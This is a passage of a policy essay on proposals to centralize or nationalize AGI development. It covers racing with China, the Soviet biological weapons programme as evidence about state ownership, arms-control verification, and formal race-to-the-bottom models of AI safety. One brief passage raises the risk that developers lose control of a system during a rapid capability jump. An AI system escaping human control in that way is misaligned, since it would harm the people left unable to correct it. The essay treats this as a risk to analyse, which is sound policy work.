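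Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project's leaders to remain free to give up the race if they find that they cannot build AGI safely. This addresses the weak point in the lead-time argument, and her proposed pause rules and oversight board would give someone the authority to use the lead to pause development.

Belfield would bring in America's allies and keep the companies as partners. He bases the plan on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with money and parts from several allied countries, though he admits the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending. The allies have bargaining power because American AI depends on chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. A pilot project would train one frontier model. If it went well, the partnership could absorb the remaining private and national projects in later stages through priority or even sole access to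 the best chips.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. A national project comes first only on security. He ranks it below private companies on peacefulness and resistance to misuse, because other countries would fear it and its own government could turn it against democracy. These rankings are one researcher's judgements. His strongest practical point is that an alliance would struggle to start a training run in secret, which might calm a rival that fears a surprise attack. Yet he too counts on a clear lead to reduce the pressure to race.

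The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *National Security Case for AI* (2024) comes closest to the left's programme. It calls for publicly owned computing, data and models, and for strict regulation of private developers. But its stated aim is to advance American national security, which it argues a few unregulated corporate champions would put at risk.

### Provoking the rival

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build superintelligence is a mistake even under the assumptions used to justify it. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China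 failed to grasp the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could still win. The first condition contradicts the assumptions, and the project would probably be too big to hide. The third requires a close race, which the United States might lose.

Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead because it leaves room for caution, but a rival two years behind has the strongest reason to attack.

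Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers even if nobody attacks. The first is that developers could lose control of the system. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so only a very rapid jump in capability would give a decisive advantage, and developers are most likely to lose control during such a jump. The second is that whoever controlled a system strong enough to dominate China could probably dominate Americans as well.

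Some analysts conclude that governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, each side likes it best when neither races, and races only if it expects the other to. If so, verification could prevent the race, because a government that could see its rival holding back would have no reason to start.

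Aschenbrenner considers such a treaty fanciful. If a few months' lead decides everything, a country that secretly restarted its programme could win before anyone reacted. He thinks the nuclear cuts of the 1980s were stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained much by cheating. He and his critics therefore disagree about whether a government could hide a superintelligence project for long enough. Katzke and Futerman think it could not, because the project would need so much equipment and would look quite different from civilian AI. The second reason has weakened since they wrote. American companies now supply closely related models to businesses and the military, so inspectors would find it harder to tell a forbidden project from a commercial one.

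Aschenbrenner largely agrees with his critics about the risk of provocation. He expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous", at least initially, and would offer China its deal only once China had clearly lost. Harris and Harris go further and want the project to feed intelligence operations that disrupt similar projects abroad, which would confirm China's worst suspicions. *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps bring that struggle about. Governments may notice AI's military value whatever anyone writes, but that doesn't mean they must treat it as a race with a single winner.

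### One Western project or several

Even someone who accepts the race with China might not want to merge the Western developers. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a research note from Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) find the case for merging much weaker than it first appears. A single project would end the race between companies, but they point out that teams inside it could still race one another, and that regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Separate companies also have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, and merging them would remove it.

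A faster American project might widen the lead over China enough to reduce the pressure to race, or it might prompt China to accelerate. The security benefit of a merger is also less certain than its supporters suggest. A single project would give spies fewer places to attack, but it might employ as many people as all the companies do now, and the government might be able to protect several projects to the same standard.

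Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing would be bad because it would concentrate too much power. It would rather improve whatever arrangement emerges than push for a merger. The paper, published as a "rough research note", is mainly useful for showing that the benefits of one big project are guesses. Forethought then examined a joint project between governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). One version follows Intelsat, the international consortium that ran early communications satellites, and treats AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon.

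### Spies inside the Manhattan Project

The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for the argument that a state would keep secrets better than a company. The US Army ran it behind fences, censored the scientists' mail and told most workers only what their own jobs required. Roosevelt did not tell his vice-president, Harry Truman, or most of Congress what it was for. This secrecy kept the project from Americans who might have overseen it, but Soviet intelligence still had at least three sources at Los Alamos. Belfield considers Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, perhaps the most important. In 1945 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. It exploded in August 1949, though the CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date.

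This history counts against a plan that relies on secrecy to preserve a lead. It doesn't suggest that a private company would have done better, and AI companies do not work under anything like wartime security. A common estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Even with the stolen design, Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model would need only enough computers to run it, so a single spy like Fuchs could wipe out a two-year lead in a day. Security writers can fairly answer that this makes state protection more urgent. It also means that a government planning to use its lead to work on safety could lose that lead without knowing.

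### How China steers private companies

China's government has far more power over companies than the US government does, yet it has not taken ownership of the country's leading AI developers. The Cairo Review calls its method state steering. Officials review the companies' security and data practices, require them to register their models, and pass on instructions through Communist Party channels. State-owned firms build computing centres and partner with the private developers, and the government influences who gets computing power.

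Beijing has practical reasons to stop short of a takeover. China's best AI companies depend on engineers who have other options, on open research networks and on commercial customers. A takeover could drive engineers away and leave the rest answering to bureaucrats, and the company might fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. The government also wants industry and public services to adopt AI, and a competitive market suits that goal better than a closed weapons programme.

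The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has engineers inside the National Security Agency helping with cyber operations against China. China is secretive, so outsiders might well miss such links. Still, the visible evidence does not suggest the single state programme that an American Manhattan Project for AI would supposedly have to beat.

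American analysts often treat Beijing's steering of private firms as nationalization in all but name, and Chinese analysts see American companies' intelligence work similarly. The Cairo Review lists several developments that could push Beijing towards stricter control, including a war over Taiwan, a serious accident and a company that resisted guidance. Perhaps the most important would be evidence that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with different aims. Even then, Beijing would probably tighten licences and put more officials inside the companies before seizing any of them. Beijing has so far lacked a reason to build a centralized project of its own, but an American one could provide it, because its purpose would be to cross that threshold first.

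## The Soviet objection and what it can prove

Critics answer both the left and the security writers with the Soviet objection, which is that a state without private firms behaved no better, so state ownership does not solve the problem. The objection had entered the AI debate by February 2024, when Garrison Lovely posted a summary of his Jacobin essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good.

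### The exchange under Lovely's post

Lovely summed up the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity". Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, agreed that competition between firms speeds up AI and makes safety harder, but replied that other economic systems produce the same drive. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons and put enormous resources into missiles, military aircraft and space. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. Grunewald also doubted that the Soviet Union had handled these technologies more safely than capitalist countries, citing the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and the Chernobyl reactor explosion in 1986.

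The spending figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The Soviet economy was perhaps half the size of America's, so Soviet leaders had to spend twice the share of it to match American spending. That is consistent with a government straining to keep up with a richer rival, but it does not show how hard the same government would have pushed if the two economies had been equal.

Grunewald also pointed to China, where he thought the state's concern with security, control and growth drove AI more than market competition did. China is good evidence that a government can want rapid AI progress for its own reasons. But private companies build the country's leading models, so it is poor evidence of how a state-owned developer would behave.

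Lovely conceded part of this. The philosopher David Chalmers had told him in an interview that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI, and Lovely said he had tried to describe AI development as it was, without predicting what would happen under another system. Still, he found it interesting that the leading laboratories were all corporations. A firm mainly wants profit, and it could make a great deal by replacing workers with machines. A government also wants stability, popular support and the respect of other countries, and AGI could undermine some of these even while adding to its wealth and military power. He thought governments were also more likely to pay for preventing a disaster, because firms can leave the rest of society to bear most of the damage.

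The Soviet Union is a poor test of Lovely's argument, because its leaders never faced a competitive election and so could worry less about popular support than an elected government must. But his observation about corporations is weak evidence too. Governments may have left AGI to private companies because officials did not believe it was near. The US government, for example, spent little on atomic research until 1941, when British calculations helped persuade officials that a bomb was feasible, and it had built one by 1945.

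Another reader gave a reason to think capitalism does make AI advance faster. Progress in AI depends on accumulating computers, and under capitalism the people who buy the computers keep the income from them, which is why Microsoft, Meta and Google were stockpiling so many. A planned economy could in theory spend 20% of its output on computers, but the officials in charge would have little incentive to do so because they would gain little more from it than any other citizen. The reader mostly regarded this as a point in capitalism's favour, but noted that anyone who fears rapid progress could draw the opposite conclusion. Grunewald accepted that capitalism probably speeds AI up, but did not think the difference was large enough to make the economic system a useful focus for preventing a catastrophe.

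The argument about computers explains why a state might invest less in a commercial technology, but it works less well for weapons. Stalin funded the atomic bomb project even though no Soviet official owned shares in it, the war had left the country in ruins, and there was a famine in 1946 and 1947.

Writers on the left have continued to stress profit. In August 2026, *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published on Schneier on Security, described the constant pursuit of slightly better models, at enormous cost, as "a corporate decision made under capitalist market incentives". That may well be right about today's companies, but Grunewald's examples concern rivalry between states, a pressure that would remain if the market incentives disappeared.

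### The case against nationalization in 2026

The argument widened once Bernie Sanders and President Trump were both talking about public stakes in AI companies. Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any government ownership, even a minority shareholding. He expects that officials would decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that companies would try to please those officials instead of making better products. He would address concerns about AI through broad taxes and general regulations.

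Thierer's main historical example is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates. The Civil Aeronautics Board used to control American airline routes and fares. President Carter asked the economist Alfred Kahn to sort out the board's problems, and Kahn concluded that the only effective remedy was to abolish the board. He had argued earlier that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of existing companies.

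Kahn was writing about prices and competition, but his point also applies to safety. A government that owned half of OpenAI and also tested its models could easily end up with a dual mandate, in which one body must both promote a technology and police its safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* gives a longer list of conflicting roles, with Washington as the industry's military partner, subsidizer, regulator, customer and shareholder at once. The institute, another free-market group, worries less that AI will escape human control than that it will become "aligned with political power".

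According to the R Street Institute, the Trump administration has already used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the firm from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer treats this as political meddling. A supporter of public ownership could cite it as proof that a public shareholder can put other goals ahead of profit. But keeping a plant open wins votes in an obvious way, and delaying an AI model for more safety tests might not.

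*No One Can Control the Future*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, questions whether anyone can tell which companies will matter. It notes that in 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to regulate the biggest technology platforms, including Facebook, as utilities. Yet the share of American teenagers who used Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. Turning Facebook into a utility, it argues, might have made the platform's dominance permanent. The Sanders bill partly avoids this problem, because new companies would also owe stock once they grew large enough. But a government that already owned half the stock of the established companies would still lose money if a newcomer displaced them.

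David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is most worried about the state's power over information. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that a "central government AI" could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and make access to services depend on approved behaviour. This danger would be greatest under a centralized project that left citizens with only one advanced model, and much smaller if a public fund merely collected dividends. Thierer shares the worry and points to Federal Communications Commission chairman Brendan Carr, who threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. But Carr needed only the power to license broadcasters to make this threat, so keeping AI companies private would not by itself protect them from the same treatment.

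None of these arguments rests on Soviet evidence. Thierer cites American regulators and OECD reports of patronage in state-owned companies, Reason cites Facebook, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute cites Washington's recent deals. Sacks's warning is about China's social credit system. Saying that the United States is not a dictatorship doesn't answer the arguments about capture and political favouritism.

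### Why the Soviet Union fell behind in computing

Some Soviet evidence supports the claim that state control stifles innovation. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025), an Oxford professor who studies work and technology, describes Zelenograd, a town on the edge of Moscow that Nikita Khrushchev's government built up as a Soviet answer to Silicon Valley. The country had plenty of talented scientists, but officials in Moscow directed all the work in Zelenograd, while Californian engineers moved between start-ups that were trying many ideas at once. Frey follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that planners could not gather the local knowledge they needed. They could manage standardized production, but when a technology was new and uncertain, they had no benchmark for judging whether a factory was doing well.

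Frey does not conclude that private ownership is enough. He thinks central direction works well for catching up with known technology but badly for inventing new technology. Japan's closely linked private firms fell behind in software for a similar reason. He gives American antitrust law some of the credit for the computer revolution, because it forced IBM to sell software separately from its machines and broke up AT&T. He also worries about concentration in today's AI industry, where he says Nvidia supplies about 92% of the specialized chips used for training.

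His forecast for AI is weaker than his history. In September 2025 he argued that large scale alone would not produce breakthroughs, partly because language models still scored only about 5% on the ARC test of problem-solving. But ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, had reported in December 2024 that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% on the original version, and 87.5% with more computing power. New training methods also contributed to the gain, but they came from OpenAI, whose alliance with Microsoft is one of his examples of the concentration he expects to stifle new ideas.

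Frey describes a Soviet Union that fell behind in computing, while Grunewald describes one that raced to build the atomic bomb. Both descriptions are accurate, because the technologies were different. Soviet bomb designers knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work, had a stolen American design and needed to satisfy one customer. Computing had thousands of possible uses, and nobody could list them in advance. Frontier AI needs huge, expensive facilities, as the bomb did, but as with computing, researchers still don't know which methods will work best.

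People who want AI to slow down might welcome a clumsy state developer. Opponents of nationalization therefore have to be careful about claiming both that the state would stifle AI and that it would race as hard as any company. Both claims can be true, though. A state project could be slow to invent things and still careless, because officials who are behind a rival have a strong reason to skip tests.

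### What a single case can refute

The Soviet arms programmes refute the claims that only firms competing for profit will race and that state ownership is enough to prevent a race. Anyone who proposes only to nationalize OpenAI therefore has no good answer to the Soviet objection. But the programmes do not prove that nationalization would do nothing to reduce racing. Similarly, a non-smoker's lung cancer proves that smoking is not the only cause of the disease, but not that smokers gain nothing by quitting.

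The profit-motive explanation is more modest, since it treats profit as the main cause of the AI race among today's companies, not the only possible one. Testing it would require looking at what these companies' investors demand, how the companies respond to a competitor's release, and whether they would slow down if their rivals did. Soviet missile factories provide no evidence on these questions.

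Nor can the Soviet case alone show that ownership makes no difference. The Soviet Union differed from the United States in several other ways that could have produced the same conduct:

- **Poverty.** A government that has to match a richer rival with fewer resources is likely to save money on protective equipment and testing, whoever owns the factories.
- **Censorship.** Officials could hide an accident because no newspaper was free to report it. A private firm under the same censors could have hidden one too.
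- **One-party rule.** A scientist who objected could not take his case to an opposition party or an independent court.

No one can tell from a single country how much of the harm came from each of these and how much from state ownership. The Soviet state might have behaved just as badly with private arms firms. Or its ownership of everything might have made each problem worse, since a dissident the state fired had no other employer to go to.

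Rivalry between states does not seem to require that either one be capitalist. A defender of the profit-motive explanation might reply that the Soviet Union raced only because a capitalist power threatened it. But the American atomic bomb was a government project, which Roosevelt started because he feared Germany. China, which like the Soviet Union had no private arms firms, built its own bomb after the Soviet Union withdrew its help, and Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969.

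### Did state ownership lead to dictatorship?

Some critics would not accept one-party rule as a separate cause. If state ownership tends to produce dictatorship, then the censorship and the prisons are among the effects of ownership, and an analysis that excludes them leaves out most of the damage. Thierer invokes Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), which warned that central planning would lead to repression.

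The order of events in Russia does not fit this well, because the dictatorship came first. The Bolsheviks began closing hostile newspapers within days of seizing power in November 1917, and dispersed the elected Constituent Assembly in January 1918. They did not nationalize most large-scale industry until that June. Britain's Labour government brought coal, railways, electricity, gas and steel into public ownership after 1945, then lost the 1951 election and left office.

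Hayek was mainly warning about planning an entire economy, which Britain never did. The current proposals would take over a single industry, which ought to make the danger smaller. But if AI comes to do much of a society's writing, research and policing, a government that directed all of it would have a means of control that nationalizing coal never provided. Sacks's warning is therefore a better reason than the Soviet precedent to fear that nationalizing AI could threaten democracy, though it depends on how capable and widely used the models become.

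### Comparisons that could isolate ownership

Judging the effect of ownership requires comparing state-owned projects with private ones under similar conditions, and with each other under different conditions. No state-owned laboratory yet competes with the leading AI companies, so the evidence has to come from other technologies.

| Comparison | What stays roughly the same | What differs | What it could reveal |
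|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union at different times | State ownership and, until near the end, one-party rule | Leaders, censorship, relations with the United States | Whether a state owner behaves better when secrecy loosens |
| State programmes in democracies and in the Soviet Union | State ownership and military secrecy | Elections, courts, a free press, wealth | How much of the Soviet conduct came from dictatorship and poverty |
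| Public and private operators in one country | Laws, inspectors and the press | Ownership | How much ownership matters by itself |

Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship in the late 1980s, while government ministries still owned the weapons plants and reactors. If officials disclosed more in those years, a change of ownership cannot be the reason. Looser censorship may not fully explain it either, because the economy was also failing and relations with the United States were improving. Since the state owned the arms industry throughout, Soviet history cannot show what private owners would have done.

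The American and British governments were elected, and both owned plants that made material for nuclear weapons. If their officials also rushed work and concealed accidents, one-party rule cannot fully explain what happened in the Soviet Union. State ownership would not necessarily be to blame either, because the plants also operated under classification, which makes it an offence to disclose information to outsiders. A private contractor bound by the same secrecy laws might have concealed just as much.

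The cleanest comparison is between public and private operators that answer to the same inspectors. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority runs nuclear power stations under the same US regulator as private utilities. If its safety record differed from theirs for decades, and the reactors were of similar age and design, ownership would be a likely cause. But no utility gains a military advantage by finishing a reactor a few months before its neighbour, so the comparison is more useful for studying care and disclosure than racing.

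## Whether a state programme races without a profit motive

The Soviet atomic bomb and Moon programmes clearly raced without private firms. The Moon programme launched its N1 rocket four times without ever test-firing the complete first stage on the ground, and all four launches failed. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a stranger case, but more useful for thinking about AI. It grew most after its main rival, the United States, had ended its own programme, and while a treaty signed by both governments banned such weapons.

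### A treaty without inspectors

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up offensive biological weapons. American officials destroyed the stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the laboratories to other work. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed an international ban. The British draft covered research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators dropped both provisions, as the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

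Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It banned them from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but gave none of them the right to inspect another's laboratories. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Late in 1971, with the Biological Weapons Convention nearly finished, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. The programme dated from 1928 and had relied on germs found in nature. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a second generation that used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. Soon after the convention, the government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization, to do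 much of this work.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts the programme's staff at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers. They worked at 40 to 50 facilities, which Biopreparat shared with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. At least seven or eight factories were kept ready for a major war and could have begun making thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order.

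No shareholder gained from any of this. But the American programme had also belonged to the state, and a president closed it with a single decision. It is a fair point in favour of public ownership that a government can shut its own weapons laboratory without compensating investors or fighting a company in court. Soviet leaders had at least as much power to stop their programme, but they expanded it at nearly the same time as the American one closed.

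### What the Kremlin papers prove

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain and described how large the programme was. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Much of what outsiders know about the laboratories comes from these two men and from about a dozen other former Soviet scientists who talked to Leitenberg and Zilinskas.

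The best written evidence is the papers that Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, kept from the last years of the Soviet Union. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, the journalist David Hoffman (2010) uses them to trace how the leadership reacted to Pasechnik's defection. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, and the ministry backed down within a day.

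On May 14, 1990, the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart from prepared notes that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Leitenberg says the papers leave no doubt that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme while denying it to Western leaders. Hoffman thinks Gorbachev's role before Zaikov's letter is unclear. On either account Gorbachev knew by mid-May, and the denials continued for at least another year.

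These papers start in 1986, so they do not show why the leadership expanded the programme in 1971. The earlier decisions are still secret. The defectors cannot explain the expansion either, since, as Zilinskas points out, even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to follow the leadership's decisions. The managers learned some of what they knew from military scientists in relaxed moments.

Some of the defectors' claims have not held up. Alibek said the Soviet military had prepared long-range missiles to carry germs to American cities. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the Soviets never finished or tested such a weapon, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They could confirm only aircraft sprayers and small bomblets, which could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. Carus (2014), in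 his *Book Review* of their history, finds it hard to believe that so large an effort produced so little, and blames Russian secrecy for most of the gaps in it.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had existed and had broken the convention. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to denying it. Yeltsin's admission, Katayev's papers and the scientists' testimony establish the main facts, but the motive remains uncertain.

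### Why it grew

One possible motive was the belief that the United States was cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American germ and chemical weapons. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept telling the Soviets that the American programme continued in secret. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of the year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas contend that Soviet officials increased anthrax production because they falsely believed the Americans were doing the same (*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012).

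There is little evidence that the American deception spurred the Soviet programme. Leitenberg notes that the Central Committee papers never mention the deception, and that Soviet intelligence never found the supposed secret laboratories. He also says no other country had such a programme in 1928, so the deception cannot explain how the Soviet one began. It probably only strengthened an existing suspicion.

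Soviet biologists also had their own reasons to promote a weapons programme. Stalin's regime had wrecked Soviet genetics for political reasons, and by the late 1960s the country was far behind the West in the field. Some biologists decided to "play the military card", as Zilinskas puts it, and used the promise of new weapons to get money for modern biology. They had no shares to profit from, but they stood to gain budgets, equipment and posts. Researchers in a publicly owned AI laboratory would have a similar reason to tell ministers that the next model was vital to national security.

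The programme shows that a state without private firms can pursue a dangerous technology in secret for decades, despite having promised not to. It is weaker evidence that such a state will race, in the sense of cutting safety or speeding up because a rival might get there first. The rival had ended its own programme, and nobody can yet show how far Soviet leaders believed it was continuing.

### Agreements that someone could check

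In May 1972, a month after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Leonid Brezhnev's government signed an agreement with the United States that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. It broadly kept to the missile limits, which the Americans could check by using satellites to count silos and submarines. It broke the convention, and satellite images could not show whether a factory made vaccines or weapons. The comparison isn't perfect, because the missile limits were generous and required Moscow to give up little.

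Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, let in foreigners whom his predecessors had kept out. In August 1985 the Soviet Union paused its nuclear tests and wanted the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a complete test ban. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. That July, American and Soviet scientists set up seismometers in Kazakhstan, around 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site, to find out how small an explosion they could detect.

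They showed that instruments close to a test site could detect very small blasts, and that Moscow would tolerate American scientists near one of its most secret places. But they were not checking compliance with a treaty. When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the authorities made the scientists switch off their instruments during the explosions.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared its missiles, and the other sent inspectors to check the list, watch the missiles being destroyed and return at short notice. American inspectors constantly watched the gates of a state missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Utah run by a private company, Hercules. By the summer of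 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile after that.

Gorbachev made the inspections possible, and he may have accepted them because he had already decided to give up the missiles and had nothing left to hide. But Biopreparat kept working while he was in charge, so a reforming leader was not enough to end a programme that no foreigner could inspect.

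Leitenberg attributes this partly to Soviet military officials, who habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Inspectors would have given both Gorbachev and the Americans an independent account of what Soviet laboratories were doing. British and American experts visited some sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious, but the convention gave them no right to return or to demand an explanation.

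Yeltsin's record is better evidence that a willing leader is not enough to end a programme. He promised in 1992 to abolish this one but left the officials who had run it in their jobs. That September his government agreed to give Western visitors access to the military laboratories. Russian negotiators then stalled from 1993 to 1996, until the agreement collapsed. Outsiders still do not know whether or when the military work ended. Without inspection, neither a leader who decides to stop nor his rivals can be confident that his subordinates have obeyed.

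### A model with no shareholders in it

History cannot isolate rivalry from the other pressures on Soviet officials, but a mathematical model can. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The teams could be companies or governments. Each team chooses how careful to be, given what it expects the others to do, and the result depends on five things:

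- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- **Safety (s)** runs from 0 to 1. It slows a team down, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. It is also the probability that the winner's AI does not cause a disaster.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
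- **The number of teams (n)** is the same throughout the race.
- **Knowledge** differs between three versions of the model. Teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

The model is easiest to follow when everyone's capability is public. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, which is the chance s that the leader's AI works, multiplied by the value 1 − e that the runner-up places on a rival's success. The two are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose a higher s, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it.

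A team that leads by 0.1 can therefore maintain a safety level of only 10% when enmity is 1, and 20% when enmity is 0.5. It can be completely safe once its lead is at least as large as the enmity. The overall risk of disaster is the average risk across all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en |
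| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1), where x is the winner's capability | 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if μ is below en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] if μ is greater than e |

When μ is 1, information is public and enmity is 1, the risk is 83% with five teams (1 − 1/6) and 67% with two (1 − 1/3). Fewer teams are safer because the best two are likely to be further apart. The average gap between them is one-sixth with five teams and one-third with two. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 67% with five teams (1 − 1/3, plus a correction of about 0.005) and 42% with two (1 − 2/3, plus about 0.083).

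| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These percentages depend heavily on μ, which nobody knows how to measure for AI, so they are not forecasts. If μ were 3, the public-information risks at an enmity of 1 would fall to 54% for five teams and 30% for two. The direction of the effects matters more than the exact figures. With public information, halving the enmity among five teams reduces the risk about as much as cutting the number of teams from five to two.

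The model does not require the prize to be profit. A company may have high enmity because a rival's success would ruin its investors, and a government may have it because a rival's success could end its independence. Both will cut corners to keep the rival from winning. Profit may still be the reason enmity is high among today's companies, but ministries that fear each other enough will race just as hard.

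### Sharing the prize

If enmity drives the race, making defeat less painful should slow it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by having every developer promise to give away a share of any enormous profits. Losers then have less to fear, as long as they value what the money is spent on.

If the winner gives away a share τ, and the teams consider the donated money a fraction w as bad as a disaster, the enmity falls to (1 − τ)/(1 − τw) times its old level. For example, if the winner gives away half and w is 0.4, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625, and the risk of disaster for five fully informed teams drops from 83% to 73%.

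Bernie Sanders's plan would also take half of each company's stock, but if the losing company's owners saw the public's half as a complete loss, w would be 1 and their enmity would not fall. The Chinese government would have even less reason to care about a fund that pays only Americans. To calm an international race, the winner would have to share its gains with the country that lost, and the loser would have to trust it to do so. Bova and colleagues admit that a company with such a powerful technology might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to hold it to its pledge, and a government would be even harder to sue.

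### What merging a country's firms would change

Suppose the five teams are four American companies and one Chinese developer, and the American companies merge, leaving two teams. If enmity stays at 1, the risk of disaster with public information falls from 83% to 67%. This supports the security writers' case for a merger, but the risk is still high, and the merger does not change the hostility between Washington and Beijing.

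Nationalization might also increase that hostility. Companies that compete for customers may not see a rival's success as a catastrophe, but governments that expect a decisive weapon might. Moving from five teams with an enmity of 0.5 to two teams with an enmity of 1 leaves the risk unchanged at 67%, so greater fear between the states would cancel the benefit of merging the companies.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that enmity is equal between all teams, but the same reasoning works when it varies. Suppose the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of another American company, with an enmity of 0.5 between them, and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese developer, with an enmity of 1. Either rival limits the leader to a safety level of 20%. If the two American companies merge, the Chinese developer still limits the merged project to 20%. The merger makes the project safer only if pooling staff and computers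 increases its lead, or if the two governments come to fear each other less.

Later models of races between states support this emphasis on hostility. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model a small lead only improves a state's chances, and races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters more. This counts against a project whose supporters expect superintelligence to decide everything. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Centre for the Governance of AI) finds that a country that is behind will hold back a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the country is not very capable. A capable country that feels deeply threatened may use the technology before it catches up.

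The models give different answers about whether countries should know how far along their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is safest, because teams that cannot tell whether they are close behind have less reason to take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect of openness depends on the gap between rivals, who compete harder if they learn they are close and relax if they learn they are far apart.

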